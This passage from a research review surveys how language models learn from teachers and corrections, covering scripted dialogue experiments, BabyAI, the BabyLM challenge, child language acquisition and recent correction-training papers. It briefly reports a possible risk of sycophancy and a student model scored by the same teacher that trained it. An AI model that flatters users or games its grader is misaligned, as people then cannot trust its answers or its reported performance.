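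The remedy was to sort the teacher's replies into groups and train on each group equally often, drawing on older conversations when the new ones contained few mistakes. With this balancing, accuracy stayed between 97% and 99%. Giving random answers also helped, but accuracy still fell to 26% in the fourth round when a quarter of the answers were random, and it held steady only when half were. Users would probably not tolerate an agent that guesses half the time, so balancing is more practical. Adding reward-based imitation also prevented the collapse, presumably because it keeps training the network on rewarded answers even when the replies have become uninformative.

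Balancing was easy here because the script had only a few ways of saying yes or no. If teachers replied in their own words, a developer would need a reliable way to sort the replies before balancing them. Li and colleagues later tried the methods with crowdworkers as teachers, whose replies are much more varied.

### How many demonstrations a simple instruction takes

In *BabyAI*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) set out to measure the smallest number of lessons a learner needs, which none of the work above tried to do. Their learner moves around a grid of rooms containing balls, boxes, keys and doors, and follows instructions such as "put the red ball next to the box on your left". It sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it. The instructions come from a small, unambiguous subset of English that still allows about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ sentences, too many for the learner to memorise.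 The learner never speaks, so it is not a dialogue agent, but it has to learn what words mean.

A hand-written program plays the teacher by carrying out each instruction while the learner watches. The program plans its route using only the squares it has already explored, so it can't use knowledge that the learner could never get. It does have an advantage with language, because it receives each instruction already analysed and doesn't have to interpret the sentence.

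Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained networks from scratch on these demonstrations and estimated how many a network needed to succeed 99% of the time. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the learner acts by itself and is rewarded only for completing the task. For three of the tasks, they tried an interactive method in which the learner began with 1,024 demonstrations and the teacher repeatedly added demonstrations of tasks that the learner had just failed.

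| Task | Ordinary demonstrations | Interactive demonstrations | Reinforcement learning attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball, among grey boxes | 8,400–12,400 | 1,700–1,900 | 15,900–17,400 |
| Go to the red ball, among objects of any colour | 50,000–62,000 | 32,000–36,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
| Go to a named object in one room | 149,000–193,000 | 93,000–107,000 | 0.9–1.1 million |
| Pick up an object, sometimes identified by its position | 204,000–241,000 | not tested | 1.4–1.6 million |
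| Put one object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | not tested | 2.2–2.7 million |
| Go to a named object in a maze of nine rooms | 341,000–409,000 | not tested | 0.8–2.0 million |

If each demonstration took a person ten seconds, teaching the learner to go to a named object in one room would take 410 to 540 hours. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that human teaching would become realistic only if learners needed at least a thousand times fewer examples. A thousandfold reduction would shorten this lesson to about half an hour.

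Interaction cut the number of demonstrations to a quarter or less on the easiest task, but only by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on the other two. In theory, interaction can give exponential savings on problems like finding a spending limit. Following instructions evidently isn't that kind of problem, at least for these networks and this way of choosing lessons.

The number of demonstrations needed also depended on the teacher. On the easiest task, the learner needed only 1,500–2,100 demonstrations when they came from another network that had mastered the task by reinforcement learning. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to the two networks having the same design. Humans are built very differently from any network, so a human teacher may be harder to imitate than even the script.

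What the learner practised first also affected how many demonstrations the maze task required. Starting with going to named objects in one room roughly halved the number, but starting in a maze with only one object, where the learner could ignore the instruction, raised it to between 444,000 and 602,000.

Two years later, *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) made three small changes to the network, including a different way of representing its observations. The network could then find the red ball among objects of any colour 99.3% of the time after 5,000 demonstrations, about a tenth as many as before. On this task, the better design reduced the number of demonstrations needed far more than interactive teaching had. On the hardest task, which combines all the skills, success after a million demonstrations rose from 77% to 90.4%. But with only 5,000 demonstrations of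 putting one object next to another, the new network succeeded 12.5% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the old one.

Pretraining then removed most of the need for demonstrations. In *BALROG* (2024), a set of games for testing language models, GPT-4o averaged 77.6% progress on five BabyAI tasks described in text, while a Llama model with one billion weights averaged 8%. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports 94.4% for OpenAI's o3 on its own selection of BabyAI tasks, and 96.7% for a much smaller pretrained model after reinforcement learning. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the tasks and how they are presented differ. Still, general-purpose models could follow most of the instructions without hundreds of thousands of demonstrations from the script. They had learned the meanings of words like "red", "behind" and "next to" from text.

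Training a network from scratch still takes many demonstrations. *ZeroHero* (2026) trained small networks this way on expert demonstrations. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they completed 0.8–3.4% of tasks after the smallest set of demonstrations, and the best reached 58% after the largest. Making the network larger was no substitute for more demonstrations. In a set of household tasks carried out through dialogue, a network with 10 million weights reached 67.2%, but one with 50 million reached only 41.0% on the same demonstrations.

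### What the scripts left untested

The toy stories use only a few people, rooms and verbs, and a single sentence of the story answers each question. A network that answers all of them correctly has learned to match names with places, which is a tiny part of a language. The results do not show how the number of lessons would grow with the vocabulary. The film questions cover about 75,000 people, titles and other items, but they follow templates, so they contain many names and few kinds of sentence.

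The fixed lists also made the task easier. The network chose its answers from a list, and in forward prediction it chose the teacher's reply from a list too. It never had to produce a sentence or handle a reply that nobody had written in advance. Weston thought that almost any reply in a conversation could serve as feedback, but tested only verdicts, corrections, hints and facts.

The scripted teachers' feedback was also always correct. This was true even in the transcripts where only 1% of the student's answers were right, so those transcripts don't show how teacher errors affect learning. If a teacher wrongly praised "bedroom", reward-based imitation would copy the mistake. Forward prediction would be trained to predict the praise, which it could do only by giving "bedroom" a high probability. A few such errors among many correct replies might do little harm, but none of these experiments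 measured how many it would take to impair learning.

Some evidence suggests that scripted dialogues prepare learners for human language less well than one would expect from their volume. In an experiment with learners that could ask questions, *Teaching Machines to Converse* compared about 10,000 dialogues written with crowdworkers with more than 100,000 scripted ones. The best networks trained on the human dialogues answered 77% and 80% of human teachers' questions correctly on two tasks, compared with 71% and 79% for those trained on scripted dialogues. The difference on the second task is very small, but the scripted set was at least ten times larger.

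### Forward prediction in pretrained models

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of forward prediction that needs no fixed lists, and cites Weston's method as a forerunner. The learner, a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion weights, attempts a problem, receives a written critique from a teacher and tries again. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, it trains to write the teacher's critique, word by word, from the problem and its own attempt.

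Song and colleagues tested the learner on its first attempts, without critiques. It solved 6% of logic puzzles about who is lying before training and 37% after reinforcement learning with rewards alone. It solved 35% when it saw critiques during training but did not have to predict them, and 88% when it also had to predict them. The gains on competition mathematics were much smaller, for example from 53% to 57% on one test.

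The explanation is similar to the one for the toy stories. A learner that succeeds in only a fraction ε of its attempts needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to get useful information from rewards, but it gets a critique after every failed attempt. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses the same idea to teach self-correction. The teacher has information that the learner lacks, and the learner has to predict the teacher's objections from the faulty answer alone. Afterwards, the learner can criticise its own work without a teacher.

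The teacher in Song and colleagues' experiments was a language model with about thirty times as many weights as the learner, so part of the improvement may have come from transferring knowledge from a stronger model to a weaker one. A human teacher would have had to write every critique by hand.

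## Children, and models given a child's amount of language

Children are the usual evidence that a learner can acquire a language from little data with help from people. They prove that a human amount of data is enough for some kind of learner. It is harder to say whether conversation is the reason that amount is enough, because children differ from language models in many other ways.

### How much a child hears

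Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech addressed to other people. That is 26 to 91 million words by age 13. The estimate relies on day-long recordings of American families.

Other estimates are higher. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, extrapolate from the same recordings to between 100 million and a billion words by age 13. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, put the total at about 50 million words by age five, when children already process syntax much as adults do. That is about 10 million words a year, above Warstadt and colleagues' range.

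The disagreement hardly matters next to the size of a modern pretraining set. Microsoft AI's 30 trillion tokens are roughly 22.5 trillion words, or 225,000 times as many as in a childhood of 100 million words. If a child heard a billion words, the set would still be 22,500 times as large.

### Whether parents' corrections matter

Parents seldom tell a two-year-old that a sentence is ungrammatical. But they do react a little differently to ungrammatical sentences, for instance by asking "What?" somewhat more often. Linguists have argued for decades about whether a child could learn grammar from such reactions, which they call negative evidence.

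The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *Negative Evidence in Language Acquisition* (1993) that parents' reactions are too weak a signal to teach children which of their sentences are wrong. He calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word more than 85 times before the reactions showed with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical. The number is so high because parents let most sentences pass without comment, whether or not they are grammatical. If a parent queries 20% of a child's ungrammatical sentences and 12% of the grammatical ones, for example, one reaction gives the child less than a hundredth of a bit of information about whether the sentence was grammatical. Marcus added that no type of reaction reaches all children at all ages for all kinds of error, and concluded that children must have some internal way of unlearning their mistakes.

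Chouinard and Clark replied in *Adult Reformulations of Child Errors as Negative Evidence* (2003) with recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Parents often checked what a child meant by saying it again correctly. If a child says "I falled" and her father asks "You fell?", only the form differs, so she can work out what was wrong. In his calculation, Marcus treats the parent's reaction as something like Weston's bare "right" or "wrong". A reformulation also supplies the answer, so one could be worth many queries. The parents reformulated faulty sentences more often than they repeated correct ones, and the children sometimes took up the corrected form in their next turn. The recordings can't show whether a child would have dropped the error anyway.

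Later studies offer some support for both sides. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Saxton and colleagues in which corrections influenced children's speech both immediately and after a delay. It also cites evidence that parents react more to a missing subject than to some other errors, which fits Marcus's complaint about coverage.

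Recent research on *communicative feedback* puts less weight on deliberate correction. A parent who asks for clarification may only want to know what the child meant, but the child still learns from the question that the message failed. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Nikolaus and Fourtassi tried this on a small language model. They used transcripts of family conversations to predict which utterances would make a parent ask for clarification, and rewarded the model for utterances that wouldn't. The model produced fewer ungrammatical sentences, but its scores on grammar tests hardly changed. It may simply have learned to stick to sentences it could already get right.

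Conversation with adults may not be necessary for children to learn a language. Bazin and colleagues note that among the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, adults address very little speech to young children. In studies of children learning English, however, speech addressed to the child matters a good deal and overheard speech has little effect.

### What else a child has

A child who hears "accordion" can usually see the accordion, and the speaker is often looking or pointing at it. She can also ask for things and find out whether she gets them. A language model in pretraining has only the text. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model does have some advantages, such as text that is already divided into words, while an infant has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound.

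Children may also start with evolved expectations about language. The standard argument, from Noam Chomsky, is that the sentences a child hears fit many possible grammars, yet children reliably settle on the right one. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A child who had heard only short sentences might just as reasonably conclude that the first "is" moves, and would then say "Is the boy who smiling is happy?"

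A network with no built-in knowledge of grammar could refute the argument by learning the right rule from a child's amount of input, but none has yet done so convincingly. Models trained on transcripts of speech to children favored the wrong rule, which is based on word order. Bazin and colleagues report that models barely beat chance at forming questions, whether trained on 10 million or 50 million words. These results don't prove that children have an innate grammar, but they do mean that the best-known networks need either more data than a child gets or something else that the child has.

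### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023 a group of university and industry researchers has run a yearly competition, the BabyLM challenge, to see how much a model can learn from a child's amount of language. Entrants train a model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply a collection of texts, but entrants may use others of the same total length. In 2025 the supplied 100-million-word version contained 29 million words of speech to and by children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, and the rest from simple encyclopedia articles and adult conversation. Since 2025 a model may go over its text only about ten times, so it processes up to a billion words in all.

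The best-known test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The dogs are asleep" and "The dogs is asleep". A model passes an item if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Other tests cover general knowledge, reading comprehension after fine-tuning, and *entity tracking*, which means working out what is in a box after a series of moves. The organisers also measure whether a model resembles people, for example whether human readers slow down at the words to which the model assigns a low probability.

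The best small models come close to people on grammar. GPT-BERT scored 81% on the grammar test BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while an individual person scores roughly 90%. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winner of the first challenge, in 2023, did better on their tests than models trained on trillions of words. Both models gained mainly from a better network design and from learning to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas most dialogue agents learn only to predict the next word. Ordering the training material from simple to difficult, as in Mikolov and colleagues' proposed kindergarten, mostly did not help.

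These models are much worse at conversation than at grammar. Salhan and colleagues asked BabyLlama, an earlier entry in the BabyLM Challenge, what it liked to do in summer. It repeated the question, then wrote that winter was about to begin and that the months were "hotter and colder". *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on 100 million words are also much worse than children at recognising whether a reply is relevant, truthful and informative enough.

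Charpentier and colleagues found that their data limits are too small for reliable in-context learning, and they cite evidence that the internal mechanism behind it develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A model trained on a child's amount of language therefore can't be counted on to use a correction later in the same conversation, as any pretrained assistant can, so teaching it through conversation requires changing its weights.

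### Adding a teacher

In 2025 the organisers added an interaction track, in which a pretrained model could teach the small one. The student could read at most 100 million words of text, not counting repeats but including everything the teacher wrote, and could write at most 100 million. The teacher could rate, correct or rewrite the student's text, but the student had no access to the teacher's weights or the probabilities it assigned to words. Copying those probabilities would have transferred what the teacher had learned much more directly.

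The organisers' own baseline used corrections. The student read the first half of a passage and continued it. The teacher, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, then rewrote the continuation to make it grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student trained first on the rewritten passage and then to prefer the teacher's version to its own. It repeated this process for 20 rounds.

Four participants entered ten models, several of them versions of one another. The table compares the main ones with two models that had no teacher. The overall figure is the average of the other two columns.

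| Model | Teaching | Language tasks | Likeness to people | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | None | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |
| Storytelling model (track winner) | Ratings of its stories | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| Organisers' baseline | Rewritten continuations | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| CLASS-IT | Fine-tuning on instructions | 52.9 | 20.4 | 36.6 |
| GPT-2 | None | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| Best-scoring listed model trained on family dialogue | Ratings of its replies | 50.1 | 7.0 | 28.5 |

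The fairest comparison is with the organisers' GPT-2 baseline, because the storytelling model uses the same network design. With a teacher, that design gained about a point overall. The gain came entirely from greater likeness to people, and the model did slightly worse on the language tasks. GPT-BERT's different design and training objective added about seven points without a teacher. The average could still hide gains in the particular skills each teacher tried to teach.

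**Storytelling.** Mayer Martins and colleagues had the student continue the same fairy-tale opening 331,200 times. Llama 3.1 scored each story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity, and these scores, plus a small bonus for length, were the reward for reinforcement learning. A student that had processed 90 million words before these lessons scored better than one that had processed 500 million and had no lessons. The lessons used only a million words of input, which Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude were worth 410 million words of ordinary pretraining.

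That figure needs some discounting. The student had been trained to score well with the same teacher that gave the final scores, and nobody checked with human readers whether the stories had improved as much. "Input" also leaves out the 20 million words that the student wrote. The lessons took 20 hours of computing on one processor, whereas 900 million words of pretraining took less than ten hours. If a person needed thirty seconds to read and score each story, the lessons would take 2,760 hours.

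Independent tests show some transfer. The most heavily pretrained student improved from 30.3% to 33.1% on entity tracking, which is plausible, since writing a coherent story requires keeping track of its characters and objects. Its grammar stayed about the same, and readability improved less than coherence and creativity. A student that had processed only 20 million words gained almost nothing from the lessons, apparently because it wrote too few passable stories to learn much from the ratings. Weston's networks had the same difficulty when the student was nearly always wrong.

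Padovani and colleagues trained a model on 10 million words of conversation between children and the adults around them. The model could tell a child's real reply to a parent from a random one 64.3% of the time, compared with 58.1% for an ordinary baseline model, but it was much worse at grammar (56% on BLiMP, against 72%). Further training on 18,000 pairs of real and random replies raised its accuracy at identifying the real reply to 68.4% and left its grammar unchanged. The test pairs were built the same way as the training pairs, so this is a fairly narrow improvement.

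Padovani and colleagues also tried something closer to live teaching, in which the model wrote its own replies and received a reward for each. They tested four kinds of reward, including ratings from a larger model and similarity to a larger model's reply. All four made the model slightly worse at picking the real reply. It evidently learned more from comparing a good reply directly with a bad one than from receiving a reward.

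Salhan and colleagues taught student models by demonstration. The student read two turns of a telephone conversation and wrote the next one, the teacher wrote a better version, and the student was trained to prefer the teacher's version. Human judges then read dialogues between teacher and student. They found the better students' turns grammatical and well connected, but not appropriate, concise or coherent. The teacher's turns failed on the same points, so either the judges were strict or the student's nonsensical turns made the whole conversation worse.

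The student scored 75.7% on BLiMP, compared with 70.5% for a model without this training. This difference is weak evidence that the teacher helped, because students that received the same kind of demonstrations scored from 56% to 76%, depending largely on the length of the passages they trained on. Salhan and colleagues also made the teacher's language harder from round to round, to test the idea that a teacher should stay just ahead of the student. This brought little benefit, and starting with the hardest language worked about as well.

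The entries suggest that feedback improves the behaviour it targets and sometimes a closely related skill, while grammar still depends on how much text the model is trained on and how it learns from that text. This probably fits Marcus's view. But none of these teachers did quite what the parents in Chouinard and Clark's study did, which was to work out what a child meant and say it back correctly. A teacher can do little of this when there is no particular meaning behind a model's output.

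### The 2026 challenge

The organisers dropped the separate track after one year. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain that it had attracted too few entries and that none had beaten the models in the main track. Entrants can now use a teacher in the main tracks. In the larger track, the student may see up to 100 million words, including the teacher's, and receive up to 100 million rewards. In the smaller track, both limits are 10 million.

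On 8 September 2026, a model by Qiushi Engine, an automated research system at Zhejiang University, led the public ranking for the smaller track with 42.25 points. The best model from any other team had 41.80. The organisers changed how they compute the average, so these scores aren't comparable with those from 2025. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system made its gains mainly by adding compact restatements of the training text and by choosing more carefully which words the model had to fill in. Neither technique involves replying to what the learner says.

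### Where the teacher's knowledge came from

The word limits apply only to the student. Llama 3.1 belongs to a family of models pretrained on up to 15 trillion tokens, as Wilcox and colleagues report, which is about 110,000 times the student's limit. When Llama rates a story or rewrites a sentence, it passes on a little of what it learned from that text. The student therefore needs less text partly because it learns from a model that needed massive data, so this kind of experiment can't show that conversation would make such data unnecessary.

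Parents also pass on what they know, and nobody thinks this makes a child's achievement less real, but parents learned to talk from a human amount of language, as did their own parents. A comparable experiment would use human teachers, or a teacher model that had itself learned from 100 million words. Such a teacher model looks unpromising because present models trained on that much language are weak at conversation. The number of ratings that the storytelling student received shows how much work human teachers would have to do.

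## Experiments that train large models to learn from corrections

Weston's networks had to learn what "no" meant. A pretrained model can read a detailed correction from the start, but it doesn't always give a better answer afterwards. Several research groups have measured how well large models use corrections within a conversation, and two Google DeepMind papers describe ways to train models to use them better.

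### How well models use corrections

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models nearly ideal teaching. A second model, which had the right answer and sometimes a full solution, explained what was wrong with each attempt without revealing the answer. This could continue for up to ten rounds. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15–25% below what they would have scored by acting on all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, the models often repeated the same one or two answers, although they could have succeeded by eliminating the options they had already tried.

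Another model then sorted the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, had still not fixed. It attributed 63–100% of them, depending on the test, to Claude failing to act on a clear and accurate correction. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. The 100% figures partly reflect small samples, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Jiang and colleagues couldn't find the cause. Neither the model's confidence in its first answer nor its familiarity with the topic made a difference. Throwing out answers that the model had already given helped but did not close the gap.

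Small models may fail to learn from corrections partly because they copy their earlier mistakes. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested models that call software tools. When the transcript contained a failed call and its error message, the models repeated the identical call 19% of the time, compared with 0% without them. This happened mostly because the call was in the transcript, regardless of the content of the message after it. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) found that as a conversation goes on, models keep the correct parts of their answers but take up fewer new corrections, with the sharpest drop between the fifth and ninth turns.

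More recent models still have the problem, to very different degrees. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models and had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 842 of their revisions. Of these, 44% dealt with all of the feedback, 34% with some of it and 22% with none. In one task, GPT-5.2 was supposed to advise on side jobs and decline questions about anything else. The feedback pointed out that it should not have discussed whether AI makes painting irrelevant, but every later attempt discussed it again and changed only the recommended side job. On programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of the previous attempt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never submitted a copy. Many revisions that dealt with all of the feedback still failed because they broke something that had been right before.

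Corrections help on average. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback raised the share of problems that a large model fixed in a set of naturalistic examples from 70% to 89%. For a small model, the share rose from 26% to 53%.

Comparisons without a no-feedback condition are harder to interpret, because a model will solve more problems in ten attempts than in one, even without useful feedback. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, separated the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts using 13 open models, each of which served as both learner and teacher. The table gives the average improvement between the first and tenth attempts, in percentage points.

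| Task | Retrying without feedback | Feedback from itself | Feedback from its best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Programming contests | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retrying alone produced about half the improvement that learners made with their best teacher. The true share is probably higher, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each learner after seeing the results.

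They also found that the improvement depended much more on the learning model than on the teaching model, and that models with similar first-attempt scores could gain very different amounts from feedback. Yen and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.08) between how much a model gained from independent retries and how much it gained from feedback. Using corrections therefore seems to be a separate skill, which developers might be able to train.

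### Practising with a teacher who has the answer

The idea of training this skill predates today's large models. *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning* (2018) repeatedly trained a model on its own mistakes and the matching corrections across many tasks, so that it could learn a new task from a few corrections. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It takes the term *social meta-learning* from research on children, where it means learning how to learn from other people.

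Their method turns a mathematics problem into a conversation. The learner reads the problem and proposes a solution, and a program checks it. If the solution is wrong, a teacher model that has the correct answer offers guidance, and the learner tries again. The conversation ends when the learner succeeds or has had four turns. For programming problems, the teacher instead has the results of running the learner's code on test cases. The teacher can be a frozen copy of the learner, because its advantage is access to the answer rather than greater mathematical ability.

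The whole conversation then earns a single reward, 1 if the learner reached a correct solution and 0 if it didn't. Nobody scores the individual turns. To work out how strongly to reinforce each conversation, the training program runs eight separate conversations about the same problem and compares them. Conversation k, with reward rₖ, gets the *advantage*

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards).

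If two of the eight conversations succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.6. Training makes what the learner wrote in the two successful conversations more probable and what it wrote in the other six less probable. If only one conversation had succeeded, its advantage would have been about 2.6, so a rare success has more influence. Cook and colleagues also discount the reward by a factor of 0.7 per turn, which favours reaching the solution quickly.

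If all eight conversations fail, every reward equals the mean and the learner gets nothing from the problem. This often happens when a model practises hard problems alone. With a few hints, one or two of the eight conversations may succeed, so the learner can learn from problems it couldn't have solved in one attempt.

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback only when every attempt at a problem fails. A model then writes a short account of what went wrong, and the learner makes a new set of attempts with that advice. After this training on 4,000 mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion weights averaged 46.3% on eight tests of mathematics and science, compared with 39.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The method of Song and colleagues, in which the learner predicts the teacher's critiques, averaged 39.1% in the same comparison, so the large gain they found on logic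 puzzles may not extend to other subjects.

### What the practice improved

Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, on 2,000 Olympiad-level mathematics problems and tested it on 500 others. For comparison, they trained the same model by reinforcement learning on single attempts. One version made 32 attempts at each problem instead of eight, to give it a similar amount of practice.

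That version did about as well on the first attempt as the model trained through conversation, but it fell further behind as the conversations went on. The model trained through conversation kept improving for ten turns, although it had practised with no more than four. Cook and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on its own successful conversations, which worked less well than reinforcement learning.

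The benefit carried over between subjects. After training on mathematics, the model was no better at solving programming problems on the first attempt, but it improved more once a teacher commented on its test results. Training on programming likewise helped it use corrections in mathematics. This is fairly good evidence that the model had learned something about using feedback, not just more mathematics.

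In another test, a simulated "lazy user" revealed a problem one piece at a time and gave no corrections. The learner had to put the pieces together without settling on an answer too early. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after different kinds of training on mathematics.

| Training | Maths, given whole | Maths, in pieces | Code, given whole | Code, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
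| No further training | 92.0 | 62.7 | 76.3 | 51.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, single attempts | 94.4 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 51.6 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 93.2 | 67.1 | 75.8 | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, conversations | 94.1 | 69.9 | 76.2 | 54.8 |

Training through conversation raised the model's scores by about 7 points in mathematics and 3 in programming when it received problems in pieces. The trained model still scored 24 points lower on mathematics problems given in pieces than on those given whole.

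Cook and colleagues also found that a stronger teacher model helped an untrained learner considerably during a test, but that using one for training made little difference. A developer could therefore train the skill cheaply, using a copy of the learner as the teacher, and bring in better teachers, perhaps people, later.

### Teaching the model to ask

The training rewards any conversation that ends in a correct solution, so a learner could discover that asking the teacher a question helps, but it did so only slowly. Cook and colleagues therefore added an earlier stage called *Q-priming* (question priming).

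They first generate conversations in which some of the learner's wrong answers are replaced by questions. The probability of a replacement at turn t is 0.75^t, so it falls from 75% on the first turn to about 32% on the fourth. To produce each question, they show the model its failed attempt and the teacher's private information, such as the correct solution, and prompt it to write an informative question. Fine-tuning on these conversations teaches the learner to ask such questions without seeing the solution. They then apply reinforcement learning as before.

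The extra stage raised scores on the mathematics problems. On problems revealed in pieces, the model tried to answer too early far less often and was more than five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification. These results concern whether a model asks at all, which is easier to train than choosing the most informative question.

### Reinforcement learning with language feedback

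A second paper from an overlapping team, *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, uses the same basic procedure under the name *reinforcement learning with language feedback*. It extends the method to a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Such a model might need less help, since it already criticises and revises its own work as it reasons.

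In one transcript, the untrained Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong solution to a differential equation three times despite two detailed corrections, and the third time it skipped the reasoning. Larger models did better but also left many problems unsolved. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well at first on a set of hard applied mathematics problems, but GPT-5 improved more from the teacher's comments.

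The team trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on a private set of mathematics problems, with a teacher told not to reveal the answers. An automatic check found that the teacher revealed them in only 0.3% of cases in tests of untrained models. On the applied mathematics set, the trained model nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also improved on three other kinds of problem when a teacher helped.

| Task, with a teacher | Untrained | Trained on single attempts | Trained through conversation |
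|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Programming contests | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The average gain over the untrained model was 7 points, mostly because of the linguistic puzzles. Training on single attempts gained nothing on average.

The team then tested the models on ten tasks that involve several turns but no teacher, such as poker, Wordle and mazes. The model trained through conversation averaged 53.5, compared with 48.8 for the untrained model and 48.3 for the model trained on single attempts. Two tasks accounted for about two thirds of its gain over the untrained model. Its score rose from 53 to 72 on a puzzle about sorting words into groups and from 75 to 87.5 on mazes. On code editing, it fell from 21.3 to 18.7. The training did transfer, but unevenly, and the two tasks that improved most are quite different from learning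 from a person.

The other difference in method is that one version of the model also learns to predict the teacher's criticism. That version scored higher when it criticised its own attempts, without access to the answers, than the model did with a teacher who had the answers. For problems whose answers can be checked, a lasting benefit of training with a teacher may therefore be that the model can eventually correct itself.

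### Whether the teacher's words matter

Both Google DeepMind papers compare practice in conversation with practice on single attempts. Neither tests a learner that practises over several turns with a teacher who says only "try again". Such a learner might also improve, simply by getting used to trying something different after a failure.

*Let's Try Again* trains models with almost exactly this kind of minimal feedback. It starts from the observation that models trained on single attempts often repeat themselves when told they are wrong. Cupiał and colleagues traced about half of the improvement over ten attempts to retrying, so some of the benefit of training through conversation may also come from models getting better at retrying.

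The model probably learned more than to vary its answers. Cook and colleagues measured the probability it assigned to the correct answer after each of the teacher's comments. Before training, this probability showed no clear trend. After fine-tuning on successful conversations, it rose steadily as the conversation went on. A model that had learned only to vary its answers would be unlikely to show this rise. But without a version in which the teacher says only "try again", we can't tell how much of the improvement depends on what the teacher tells the learner.

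### From model teachers to human teachers

Neither Google DeepMind method appears to have been tested with human teachers in a published trial. The argument that these models would also learn better from people is based on evidence that their improvement carried over to new subjects and to the simulated lazy user.

The main difference is that the teachers in these experiments can see the answer. Yen and colleagues show how much this matters on tasks that require specialist knowledge. Models eventually fixed 37% of their initial failures when they started afresh each time, and also 37% when they received criticism from a model that didn't know the grading criteria. When the critic knew the criteria, they fixed 74%. A person who asks an assistant about tax law because she doesn't understand it is like the uninformed critic. But she knows what she needs and when her company's financial year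 starts, and the assistant can't work those out. Human corrections are probably most valuable on such points, which mathematics problems don't test.

Paying people to give the corrections during training would also be expensive. With 2,000 problems, eight conversations about each and up to three corrections per conversation, training could require 48,000 corrections. At one minute per correction, that is 800 hours, and most people would need longer than a minute to find the mistake in an Olympiad proof. It makes more sense to have models give these corrections and save human effort for teaching the learner after training.

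The reward is another problem, because a program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code but can't check advice about a difficult colleague. In *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, Bailey (2025) studied questions with no agreed answer, such as how to plan for a pandemic. Several model agents with different worldviews discussed these questions, reflected on what was said and rewrote parts of their own instructions. In pairwise comparisons, their later answers usually beat those of agents that hadn't done this. No human taught these agents either, and answers that are judged better aren't necessarily more correct.

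In training on checkable tasks, the teacher has the right answer, so the learner nearly always does well to follow its advice and gets little practice at rejecting bad advice. The model may therefore accept false corrections as readily as true ones. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* acknowledges that the method might encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right.

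The trained model is better at using corrections, but it still learns from them only in context. Storing them in its weights requires another round of training on what users said.

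## Experiments with human teachers

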